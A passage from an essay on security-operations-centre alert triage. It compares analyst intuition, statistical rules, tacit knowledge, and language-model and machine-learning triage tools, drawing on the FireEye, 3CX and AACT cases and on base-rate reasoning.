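Examples of real attacks are also scarce. An analyst who handles 50 alerts a shift for 200 shifts a year sees 10,000 alerts. If 0.01 per cent of them come from real attacks, as in the large SOC mentioned earlier, only one will be real, and the analyst may not recognise it. The number is probably higher where software filters out much of the noise first, but it would still be small compared with the thousands of harmless alerts.

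Skill in triage is therefore likely to be uneven. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for instance, may be expert with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An analyst may likewise be very good at recognising the local backup job but no better than a newcomer at recognising an unfamiliar attack. Success with familiar alerts may then give the analyst too much confidence in judging unfamiliar ones.

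A SOC can supply some of the missing feedback by having a second analyst check a random sample of closed tickets, or by running staged attacks and then telling analysts which alerts came from the attacks. Staged attacks provide a definite answer, but they teach analysts to recognise only the methods the testers chose.

### Statistical rules and the broken leg

Kahneman's side of the dispute goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert forecasts and simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the experts' information but were more accurate in almost every case.

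Later research mostly supported him. Kahneman and Klein report that a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons between experts and formulas, largely from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the expert did better in eight.

Consistency explains much of the formulas' advantage. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then worked out the formula that best reproduced each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Because the formula contained no information that the clinician lacked, the improvement came from applying the clinician's own policy the same way every time.

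The same effect could benefit a triage agent that learns from analysts' closing decisions, as Chen, Long and Wang's does. The agent might follow the analysts' usual practice more consistently than they do. However, it would also learn any mistake they regularly make, because averaging out inconsistency doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

The conditions a formula needs resemble those for intuition. Kahneman and Klein say it needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and little risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Bank loans meet these requirements fairly well. Defaults are rare and hard to predict, but the bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to pay. A SOC may never learn which of its closed alerts were attacks, which leaves a statistical rule without reliable examples and an analyst without feedback. Meehl's results are a good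 reason to test analysts against simple rules, but they don't show that such rules would outperform analysts at triage.

Meehl also recognised an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive but too rare for the formula to include. In a SOC, a rule might correctly rate tunnels on the university's network as nearly always harmless. But if a tunnel comes from a laptop that its owner reported stolen yesterday, the analyst should set the rule aside.

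The exception is easy to abuse because anyone who dislikes a formula's result can usually find something unusual about the case, and most unusual facts are much less informative than a broken leg. Two well-known incidents show a real exception and a false one.

### FireEye and the second phone

In late November 2020, the American security company FireEye discovered intruders in its own network. Its chief executive told two committees of Congress that the discovery began with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). Such registrations are common when a popular new phone goes on sale, but FireEye's staff followed up the alert and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

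The sequence fits Klein's model well. A second phone suggests a familiar situation, in which an employee has bought a new one and should be able to confirm it. The employee denied it, so the investigators abandoned that explanation. The denial was also a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, a rare fact that justifies overriding a statistical rule. A rule based only on how often such alerts are harmless would have closed the ticket.

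In his account, Mandia doesn't say whether the person who took the alert acted on a hunch or followed a procedure that required a check. He does describe intuition at later stages. In an interview with GBH, *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (December 2020), he said his gut told him to put people on the case right away. In Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (October 2021), he recalled feeling very early on that Russian foreign intelligence was responsible. He had recognised a pattern from an intrusion he had worked on in the 1990s.

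The US government also attributed the attack to Russian intelligence, so the hunch appears to have been correct. But Mandia was more cautious in the first interview. He said the attack was very consistent with what Russia could do, acknowledged that a Chinese group might be capable of it, and based his view that a state was responsible on six to eight technical details. He may have been more certain than he was willing to say in public. The hunch may also have become clearer in his memory once he knew the answer, which is a problem with most stories about successful intuition.

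Much of the investigation was slow, deliberate work that an analyst's quick judgement could have started but not replaced. More than 100 employees worked on it. After inspecting thousands of computers, they found the earliest trace of the intruders on a server running Orion, SolarWinds's network-monitoring program. They could find nothing wrong with the server itself. Specialists then took apart an Orion update containing more than 18,000 files, about 4,000 of them executable programs, and found a hidden backdoor.

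Breaking Defense's *Why Was the SolarWinds Campaign So Difficult to Detect* (2021) asks why only one of tens of thousands of victims found the intrusion. This comparison slightly overstates FireEye's achievement. In WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, SolarWinds' chief executive estimated that 18,000 customers had downloaded the infected update, but said far fewer were affected. Mandia estimated that dozens of organisations were breached. The other customers had the backdoor but may never have had an intruder registering phones, so their analysts had less to notice.

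FireEye was also unusually well equipped, because investigating intrusions was its business. Even so, the attackers had been in its network for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. Closing an alert during those months would have looked like a correct decision until November.

### 3CX and the familiar false alarm

In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea got malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a company that sells internet telephone systems. The app carried a valid digital signature, which shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since. The signature didn't protect users because the malicious code was already in the app when 3CX signed it.

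Some security software detected the attack by watching what the app did. SentinelOne (2023) saw a sharp rise in such detections from 22 March, and its product quarantined the app automatically. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, customers raised the detections on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to treat them as SentinelOne's mistake and referred customers to that company. A week passed before another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported the attack.

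In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay. He said security products had flagged the app "quite frequently" before. The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no scanner detected malware, and "just left it at that".

Galea reasonably relied on experience, since earlier alerts about the app had been false and this one looked the same. But it is unclear how carefully the company had checked those earlier alerts. In 3CX's undated forum thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, a moderator marks a similar report as a false positive because the customer sent no further information and nobody else had reported the problem. The thread may be unrelated to the 2023 attack, but it shows how an unresolved alert can be recorded as a false positive and become part of the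 experience people use to judge the next one.

FireEye and 3CX both checked an alert of a kind that was usually harmless, but FireEye's check was much more informative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in 1,000 alerts of each kind comes from a real attack. If only one in 1,000 employees who registered a phone would wrongly deny it, a denial raises the chance of an attack from one in 1,000 to about one in two. If the VirusTotal scanners 3CX used pass 99 per cent of harmless files and 90 per cent of malware too new for them to recognise, a clean result lowers the chance only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,100.

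The reassuring evidence about 3CX was also consistent. The company was reputable, the signature was valid, the scanners found nothing and earlier alerts had come to nothing. None of this could rule out new malware that had entered the app before its release. People who dismissed the alert because they trusted the vendor treated that trust as a "broken leg", a special fact that justified overruling the software, but it was much weaker evidence than they thought.

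The 3CX and FireEye incidents show how quick judgement can succeed or fail, but not how often it does either. 3CX is famous because the behavioural detection software was right, and nobody writes about the many times such software has blocked a harmless update. There is also no count of the new-phone alerts that FireEye investigated and that turned out to be harmless. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from 3CX that people should always defer to behavioural detection.

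### Whether a language model has intuition

Software can also recognise an attack from a learned pattern before anyone can explain the verdict, which is close to what people mean by a hunch. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how the company's product blocked the infected app. Customers complained that their call centres had stopped working, and the company's researchers took almost a day to find out what the product had detected. Its machine-learning model, trained on billions of samples, had detected an unusual way of loading code into memory. The account is an advertisement, and the model was not a language model.

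Language models work in a comparable way at a basic level. The model runs the text of an alert through a long series of calculations, using numbers it acquired in training, to produce probabilities for the next word or part of a word. If the next word is the verdict, the model has produced it without writing down any intermediate steps. This is something like intuition by Simon's definition, which concerns cues and stored information rather than feelings. Whether the model experiences having a hunch is a separate question that doesn't affect triage.

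It is therefore wrong to contrast an intuitive analyst with a logical machine. A triage agent can also write out its reasoning and check it, just as FireEye's staff worked through thousands of files. For both analysts and agents, the written reasons may not describe how they reached the verdict.

Written deliberation doesn't always help either. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, the step-by-step agent did no better than the single-pass one on the attacks where both had found records, and self-review mostly made verdicts worse. These results make it hard to argue that an agent's strength lies in careful logic, though they don't show that quick verdicts are generally better.

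The experiment also limits what Meehl's findings imply about language models. His formulas did well partly because they always gave the same answer when given the same facts. An agent can change its verdict without finding new evidence. In this respect, it is more like Goldberg's clinicians than the formulas that outperformed them.

The clearer difference is in experience. A language model gets an enormous amount of practice at predicting text, with immediate feedback, because training repeatedly compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows. This teaches it a good deal about attacks, since security companies publish so many reports on them. It learns much less about how often suspicious events turn out to be harmless, because few people write up cases like a student's harmless tunnel. A model may therefore associate tunnels with attackers more strongly than the university's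 analysts do. This is a plausible inference, but the university study did not test it.

An analyst has seen few attacks but thousands of ordinary events on one network, while a model has the opposite kind of experience. Each may recognise something the other misses. Developers can give a model more relevant practice by training it on recorded attacks for which they know the correct verdicts. Training it on closed tickets gives it the same poor feedback that analysts get, because nobody knows how many of the verdicts in those tickets were wrong.

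Analysts and models also learn differently from their mistakes. An analyst who finds out that a tunnel she dismissed as benign belonged to an attacker will probably look harder at the next one. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so the agent will treat the next tunnel much as before unless someone adds the case to its instructions, stores it where the agent can look it up, or retrains the model.

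## Tacit knowledge: what analysts know but have not written down

An analyst who closes a tunnel ticket at a glance may struggle to explain how she knew it was harmless. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought much human skill is like this, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say which features they recognise it by.

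Polanyi added that the police had partly solved this problem by showing witnesses pictures of many different noses, mouths and other features, from which they could build a likeness. Someone who can't describe what they know may still be able to convey much of it with the right help.

Researchers who study SOCs often use "tacit" more loosely than Polanyi did. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites him but defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not yet been explicitly articulated". This covers both knowledge that nobody could put into words and knowledge that nobody has got round to writing down. A SOC may be able to write down the second kind for its triage agent in an afternoon.

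### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins separated these cases in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He calls knowledge relational if someone could state it but hasn't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it or don't realise that it matters. In the 1970s Collins had studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, and none of them succeeded from published papers alone. Certain wires had to be short, but a scientist could build a working laser without knowing that their length mattered.

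In a simple SOC example, a server has no recorded owner, but one analyst knows that it belongs to the physics department because she once had to ring them about it. Recording this in the device register would give her colleagues and a triage agent the same knowledge.

Collins's second kind, somatic knowledge, is held in the body. A formula can relate a cyclist's speed and lean to the turn that will keep the bicycle upright, but learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. Triage involves little bodily skill, and the nearest equivalent is probably an analyst's sense, after hundreds of alerts from a noisy rule, that the latest one looks different. Software can count how often the rule fires and track what usually happens next, but noticing an odd combination of details is harder to specify and more like recognising a face.

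Collective knowledge belongs to a group's practice, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on what road users in a particular place expect of one another. In a SOC, collective knowledge includes which alerts the team considers worth escalating. A newcomer can read the official criteria in a morning but may need weeks to learn which alerts tier 2 wants to see. The standard can also shift without announcement, such as when a bad incident makes the team more cautious.

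Different kinds of tacit knowledge lead to different kinds of disagreement with an AI system. If the system lacks information about who owns the server, the disagreement comes from an information asymmetry. If its standard for escalation differs from the team's, the difference is largely one of goals. An analyst's feel for an odd alert is the most likely to be a cognitive asymmetry, but even here she may differ from the system mainly in what she has seen. So having tacit knowledge doesn't by itself show that analysts reason differently from AI.

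Collins thought collective knowledge was the hardest kind for machines to acquire, because nobody knew how to build a machine that could take part in a society. Language models complicate his argument, since they have learned a lot from text about how societies work. But they have very little text from which to learn one team's escalation habits.

### Where the claim about SOCs comes from

Researchers described this kind of knowledge well before language models reached SOCs. For *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (2009), Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi interviewed 11 people who monitored networks for attacks, held two group discussions, followed a specialist mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. They summarised the work through a fictional analyst, Marcus, based on what they learned from the participants.

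Marcus arrives to find 38 alerts from the night before. He quickly discards several, including alerts about attacks on web-server software aimed at a machine he knows has no web server, and one about a Windows attack aimed at a Linux machine. He puts an alert about the email server near the top of his list because the whole company depends on that server. He also knows how the firewall works because he installed it.

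Many of the people Goodall and colleagues interviewed were network or system administrators who did security work as part of a wider job. They knew the machines because they looked after them. Marcus's quick dismissals, which look expert, depend on two facts that an accurate inventory could record.

In a longer series of studies, researchers worked inside SOCs. According to the *Full Program* of ACSAC, a computer security conference, Xinming Ou presented this fieldwork as a way to turn security professionals' tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, and then into algorithms and tools. Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues (2014), in *An Anthropological Approach to Studying CSIRTs*, argued that working alongside incident responders reveals unspoken practices that affect how they use their tools. Schneier (2014), in *Studying Network Incident Response Teams Using Anthropological Methods*, noted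 that a researcher had spent 15 months in a university SOC, but that the work so far was more about method than results.

Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues placed one computer science student in each of three SOCs, two corporate and one at a university, and reported on the first two months or so in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*. They say that SOCs do not write down their operational knowledge and that an outsider can learn the tacit part only through apprenticeship. But they also describe a wiki at one of the corporate SOCs, in which four teams recorded how to handle various events, how detection rules worked, how to respond to incidents and how to train new analysts, so evidently some SOCs do write down some of this knowledge.

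Sundaramurthy and colleagues also say hunches and contextual knowledge helped move two real investigations forward. In one, the company's testers warned that a web server was open to SQL injection. The analysts assumed that an outsider could have found the same weakness, so they searched the server's traffic and found at least one other address attacking it. The reasoning was sensible, but an analyst could easily have explained it to a trainee or put it in the wiki.

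Some of this knowledge stays unwritten because people don't trust outsiders with it. Jisc's *an anthropologist learns about incident response* (2014), an account of a conference talk by the embedded researchers, reports that incident responders tend to share sensitive information only with people who need to know, and that a newcomer must first show that "talking with me is worth the time". In Collins's terms, this barrier is relational. Jisc adds that people learn incident response beyond the basics by doing it, which suggests that trust alone would not be enough to pass it on.

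The studies are not fully independent, because Ou co-wrote *An Anthropological Approach to Studying CSIRTs*, the co-teaming proposal by Albanese and colleagues, and the study of the triage agent at the university. Researchers who learn a job by apprenticeship are also well placed to notice what the manuals leave out, but they may be less likely to see that a better manual could have taught them some of it.

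Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), from a different research group, agree in *‘Give Me Structure’* that tier-1 analysis rests mainly on tacit knowledge. They see this as a problem because the analysis can vary greatly between analysts and managers find it hard to measure, so they propose a structured procedure instead. Tacit knowledge can include unchecked habits as well as hard-won expertise.

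### What writing it down changes

Much of the so-called tacit knowledge in these examples is relational, meaning that analysts could put it into words but have not written it down. An analyst could state who owns the server, which machines run Linux or how often tunnels on the university network belong to students. If a SOC's triage agent lacks such facts, the obvious remedy is to record them.

A written note often leaves out some of what its author knows. Suppose a university analyst writes, "Cloudflare tunnels on this network are usually student projects." She would not apply this to a computer in the finance office, and she would be suspicious of a tunnel that opened at 3 a.m. every day. She may not think of either exception until it comes up. The note will also become less reliable in the summer, when most students have left, and the team may forget to update it.

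Adding exceptions helps, but each exception also needs interpretation. If the note excludes finance computers, someone has to decide whether it also excludes a laptop that the finance office has lent to a student. No set of instructions can answer every question about how to apply it, so the author has to rely on the reader's judgement for the rest.

An experienced colleague can fill in much of what an analyst has not written down. A language model can fill in some of it, such as why a finance computer deserves more care, whereas a traditional rule-based program would need someone to program that in. But a language model cannot guess that the finance office moved into the library building in May.

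The objection is therefore a reason to write better notes rather than to give up on them. If a note is dated, readers can judge when to be wary of it. Including the reason is even more useful. If a note records that students use tunnels to show projects to their friends, a reader can work out that this reason doesn't apply to the finance office. But analysts can only write down the reasons they are aware of.

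### Nonaka's four conversions

Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar, was more optimistic about making knowledge explicit. In a 1994 theory he argued that organisations create knowledge by repeatedly converting it between tacit and explicit forms. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, organised a study of a multinational company's SOC around his four conversions:

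| Conversion | Change | Ordinary SOC example | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | Tacit to tacit | A newcomer works beside an experienced analyst | Joined meetings and watched analysts work over shared screens |
| Externalisation | Tacit to explicit | The analyst writes down how she handles a rule | Did the job themselves and wrote out the steps |
| Combination | Explicit to explicit | Someone merges several notes into one guide | Built AI tools from playbooks, examples and their own notes |
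| Internalisation | Explicit to tacit | Newcomers use the guide until they no longer need it | Helped analysts to work the tools into their routine |

The new habits can then become the starting point for another cycle.

Collins's distinctions make the second step look less certain. An analyst can pass on her knowledge of who owns a server by writing it down. If she writes down how she recognises an odd alert, a reader may learn the description without acquiring the skill.

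Hahn and colleagues also found that language models changed the cycle. Traditional tools store or apply what people put into them, but a model combines stored documents into new text that may be wrong, so analysts treated its output as provisional. Before relying on the output, they considered whether they could inspect it easily, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether using it saved more work than checking it created.

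### Six months in a multinational's SOC

The study put two PhD students into the company's SOC for six months in 2025. It had 18 participants, including analysts, the SOC director, the company's head of information security and members of neighbouring teams. Everyone worked remotely, so the researchers couldn't learn by overhearing colleagues and had to rely on video meetings, shared screens and messages. An insider introduced and vouched for the researchers until people trusted them enough to deal with them directly.

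After a month of observation, they began to handle alerts themselves. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same fieldwork, explains that an outside company dealt with the routine cases and passed on cases that needed more expertise, or information it wasn't allowed to see.

By doing the work themselves, the researchers found informal practices that the official procedures left out. For example, when analysts could not write a good enough log search in a reasonable time, they would ask the affected user about the activity. Users could be slow to reply, and in the meantime an analyst might have to lock an account over a false positive. Someone designing a tool from the written procedure alone would have missed one of the main reasons analysts needed better searches.

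The researchers built three tools with the analysts, using small language models on the company's own systems. The first wrote log searches. The second turned the records of an incident into a root-cause analysis, a report on what had happened and why. The third looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform and drafted emails to their owners.

The search tool provides the most evidence about tacit knowledge. The company's SIEM used its supplier's own query language, and the documentation covered only fairly simple searches. The tool gave the model each analyst's request along with the three most similar stored examples. At first almost all the examples came from the supplier's website, but one came from the researchers' own experience of investigating repeated failed logins. Searches that didn't draw on that example were worse. The tool also couldn't read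 the alert, so it filled in generic or invented values.

Analysts disliked this version. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs and asked the analysts for examples from their own investigations. The analysts were happy to talk about how they worked but kept putting off writing it down, because it was an extra task and they had never documented most of those procedures. Progress was slow until the SOC director required them to do it.

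This experience fits an earlier finding. *Humans Are Dynamic* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) concluded from four years of fieldwork that a new tool or process succeeds in a SOC only if it resolves conflicts inside and around the team. Here the conflict was between clearing today's alerts and writing examples that would help with next month's, and a manager had to settle it.

Use increased after the changes, and analysts who had been sceptical began asking for new features. They could see that the researchers acted on their complaints. They also liked having a tool for confidential alerts, which they weren't allowed to paste into ChatGPT. Analysts also came to view the root-cause tool more favourably after trying successive versions on real incidents. The third tool stalled because the company had not approved automatic access to the data it needed, although analysts kept using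 it by hand.

So many things changed at once that the study can't show which of them persuaded the analysts. Nonaka's model is one explanation. A simpler one is that the first search tool had poor examples and couldn't read alerts, and the second version fixed both faults.

The evidence of lasting use is also limited. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. The researchers had built the tools, helped people use them and gathered the opinions themselves, which may have encouraged polite answers. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one SOC and ran no controlled tests of performance. The tools also didn't decide whether alerts were malicious, so the study can't show that written knowledge would bring an agent's verdicts closer to analysts' verdicts.

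It does show that the analysts' examples contained something useful that the supplier's documentation lacked, and that goodwill was not enough to get them written. The same applies to any triage agent that learns from written instructions, including agents that use the personal prompts analysts wrote at the university. Instructions can give the agent facts, reasons and the exceptions someone thought of, but they leave out whatever the author didn't realise she knew, and they go out of date unless somebody maintains them.

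### Imitating past decisions

Analysts at the multinational also suggested a tool that would show how the team had handled an earlier instance of the same alert, and another that would estimate the chance that an alert was a false positive. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a very similar system that doesn't require analysts to write anything down.

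AACT runs at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks and employs two of the three authors. It predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, based on what analysts did with similar alerts. Similar alerts are those that report the same type of activity, or involve the same user or machine at the same customer. AACT is not a language model and does not investigate alerts itself.

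The central calculation is simple:

investigation rate = alerts of this type that analysts investigated ÷ alerts of this type that analysts resolved

AACT calculates the investigation rate over the past day, week and 30 days, both for the customer concerned and across all customers. Suppose analysts have resolved 200 tunnel alerts in 30 days and investigated four of them. The 30-day rate is 2 per cent, so the rule is noisy. But if they resolved five of those alerts in the past day and investigated three, the one-day rate is 60 per cent, and something has probably changed.

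A machine-learning model uses these rates and other information, such as how long ago the customer last had an alert of this type, to give each alert a score from 0 to 1. AACT closes alerts that score below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to analysts. The analysts' decisions update the rates within five minutes.

This expresses in numbers much of what an analyst senses about a noisy rule. It also learns the team's standard for escalation from what analysts do, even if they have never discussed it. How often the customer investigated that type of alert influenced the scores more than anything else, so what AACT learns is largely specific to each customer.

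In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent. Turcotte and colleagues estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The rate therefore mainly measures how often AACT dismissed something that an analyst would have investigated. If AACT and the analyst both dismissed a real attack, that would count as a success unless somebody discovered the mistake later.

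Some alerts that AACT closed were found to be part of real incidents. In all but two cases, the same incident also set off other alerts, which AACT passed to analysts. It missed the other two incidents completely because it had learned from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

This kind of error can reinforce itself. If analysts wrongly label a few alerts as benign, the rates for similar alerts fall and AACT closes more of them, so anyone has fewer chances to notice the mistake. Turcotte and colleagues reduce the risk by continuing to send analysts a sample of alerts and by not training AACT on its own closures. They also suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts, or to labels on which several analysts agree, but neither would correct a mistake that the whole team shares.

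The researchers also tested AACT on simulated attacks, for which they knew the right answers. Trained on correct labels, it still missed 9.03 per cent of the attack alerts while removing about 95 per cent of alerts from the queue. The alerts and the threshold differed from those in live use, so this doesn't contradict the 1.36 per cent. A simple rule that used only the proportion of each alert type labelled malicious missed 12.44 per cent, so the history of each type accounted for most of the performance.

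AACT imitates analysts' decisions without capturing their reasons. If one analyst closes a tunnel alert because she knows the student and another closes one because his shift is ending, AACT records the same decision for both. It would also have no sign that an owner had reported a laptop stolen, unless the laptop had already set off other alerts that analysts took seriously.

New types of alert are also a problem. When a customer has no history with a type, AACT sets the rate to zero, the same value it gives to alerts that analysts always dismiss. It then has to use other information, such as the number of earlier alerts, to tell the two apart. *CORTEX* warns that purely statistical triage can fail when patterns are new and that it needs a large, well-kept history. The warning comes from developers of a rival approach, but AACT's use of zero shows how the problem could arise.

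### An AI apprentice

A decision has no reasons attached, and a written instruction may leave out the exceptions. Albanese and colleagues propose to capture both by having an agent learn on the job. It would work beside an analyst in a repeating cycle:

1. The analyst asks the agent to do part of an investigation, such as searching the logs for signs of misuse.
2. The agent returns a result with its evidence and reasons.
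3. The analyst accepts the result, asks for changes or explains why it is wrong.
4. The system saves the conversation, while a researcher in the SOC notes what it leaves out.
5. Developers use both records to change the agent's instructions, expand the documents it can look up or retrain the model.

An analyst who corrects the agent and explains why can teach it much more than a closed ticket would. If the analyst replies, "This tunnel matters because the laptop belongs to payroll," the agent could learn both a fact about the laptop and an exception to the usual treatment of tunnels. It would learn the exception just as the case brought it to the analyst's mind, whereas a general question might not have drawn it out.

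Analysts may not say enough for this to work. At the university, they mostly used or discarded the triage agent's drafts without comment. Deleting a recommendation shows that the analyst didn't want it, but not why.

Albanese and colleagues expect some tacit knowledge to be missing from the conversations, because they want these to serve only the investigation and don't want analysts to spend time teaching the agent. The researcher's notes are supposed to fill the gap. The researcher would also review every conversation at first, to keep factual errors and bad reasoning out of the training material. Albanese and colleagues think part-time or short placements would be enough, but they leave open whether the improvement would justify the effort.

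They also recognise that an agent trained on an analyst's corrections could reinforce or amplify the analyst's biases. Such an agent might copy mistakes, as AACT does, and give persuasive reasons for them, though a reviewer could at least check those reasons.

Apprenticeship is still mostly a proposal. Albanese and colleagues tested an early version on ten real tickets from a university SOC, using an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters. It found relevant threat intelligence for eight of them. For the other two, it invented details such as internet addresses and domain names, looked them up with its tools and produced incorrect reports. It did not learn from the analysts' feedback, so the test can't show whether apprenticeship works.

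The researchers saw early signs of tacit reasoning in the agent because it marked some alerts as low priority when they resembled harmless network scans. This presumably came from the model's general training, perhaps with help from the ticket, since the agent had not learned it from the SOC's analysts. That suggests some of what analysts learn through experience is already in public text. A better test would be whether the agent notices when the team changes its mind about what to escalate. AACT can follow such a change within minutes but can't explain it, and a written instruction stays the same until someone edits it.

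## Contextual judgement: deciding what is normal in one organisation

Contextual judgement depends on the organisation, so experience gained in one place may mislead in another. The rule of thumb that Cloudflare tunnels are usually student projects works at one university but could be disastrous at a bank. Contextual judgement has at least three parts, and an AI system may be good at one and poor at another, although people often treat it as a single skill that analysts have and AI systems lack.

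An analyst needs local facts, such as who owns a laptop and when the backups run. She also needs local base rates, meaning how often each kind of event is malicious in that organisation, before she considers the details of the case. She must also recognise which facts are relevant to the alert. For a tunnel alert, the owner's department is relevant but the laptop's warranty date is not, even though both may be in the same register.

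Much of triage depends on knowledge of this kind. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The practitioners attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct alerts that have a legitimate local explanation. For instance, a rule may warn about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it.

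Yang and colleagues measured how common such alerts were at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Of 115 million network alerts over about four years, 49 per cent were benign triggers and at least 27 per cent were failed attacks. The centre lets researchers elsewhere use its computers, so a legitimate connection can come from anywhere. At a company with a strict firewall, the same connection might be alarming.

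### The same evidence at a bank and a university

Bayes' rule shows how a base rate combines with new evidence:

odds of an attack given the evidence = odds of an attack beforehand × (chance of the evidence in an attack ÷ chance of the evidence in a harmless case)

Suppose a bank and a university use the same rule, which raises an alert when a computer opens a tunnel. The numbers here are invented. At the bank, where staff have little reason to open a tunnel, 1 in 20 of these alerts comes from an attack. At the university, 1 in 2,000 does. In both places, an analyst looking into an alert finds that the computer sent out a lot of data soon after the tunnel opened. This happens in 50 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of harmless cases, so it is ten times as likely in an attack.

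| | Bank | University |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel alerts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Alerts from attacks | 200 | 2 |
| Attacks followed by a large transfer | 100 | 1 |
| Harmless tunnels followed by a large transfer | 190 | about 200 |
| Chance of an attack, given a large transfer | about 34% | about 0.5% |

The two analysts have the same evidence and both reason correctly, but one should be seriously worried and the other much less so. If an analyst at the university used the local rate while a triage agent assumed a rate closer to the bank's, they would disagree about many alerts even though both reasoned correctly. Whether a 0.5 per cent chance justifies a phone call is a separate question, which depends on the downsides of acting.

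People often ignore the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how base rates affect software that detects attacks. He imagined a small network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events would give about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, it would give about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

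Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. Based on research on power stations and factories, he guessed that people stop trusting an alarm once about half its warnings are false.

An agent neglects a base rate when it knows the local rate and ignores it, which is an error in reasoning. If nobody has told it the rate, it lacks information instead. A simple way to tell the two apart is to give the agent the rate and see whether its verdicts move by roughly as much as Bayes' rule requires. The study of the university's tunnel tickets did not include such a test.

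The same evidence may also be stronger in one organisation than in another. If students at the university send large files at all hours, a big transfer there might be only twice as likely in an attack as in normal activity, and the chance of an attack would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. An agent given only the local base rate would still overestimate that chance.

Base rates can differ for mundane reasons. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a detection rule that looks for the text a program uses to identify itself in web requests. Some harmless applications send the same text, so an organisation that uses one of them gets an alert for every request the application makes. The paper calls this environment-specific noise, and distinguishes it from the universal noise that a badly designed rule produces on any public network.

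An analyst's sense of the local rate may not be accurate either. The supercomputing centre confirmed only 11 successful attacks during the four years of alerts, and its network alerts could not have revealed four of them. For most types of alert, a SOC will have confirmed one attack or none, which is far too few to tell a rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000.

### What practitioners blame

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for the models, drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow, and then argued against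 their own design.

One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert" (data theft). Such transfers are typical of data theft, but the model didn't account for the organisation making them every night.

About half the participants blamed unreliable output on a lack of context, and several blamed their own side for this. An engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said customers buy security products that don't work well together, or never install them, which makes it hard to connect a model to the data. An analyst who had tried language models for triage found them too generic for his customers' systems.

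The participants had done little to fix this. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to what the model reads, but only one reported using it. None had a working triage tool that drew on the organisation's past alerts.

Thurner and colleagues conclude that the central problem is the readiness of SOCs more than the capability of models. They rightly caution that the participants, who were experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged why a model failed. For example, nobody gave the manager's model the backup schedule to see whether the false alarms stopped. One analyst did see a limit in the model itself, which he thought could solve a puzzle without understanding the motive behind it. Some of the complaints may also concern models that were already old by late 2026, but a better model would not fix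 a badly kept device register.

### What happens when the records are there

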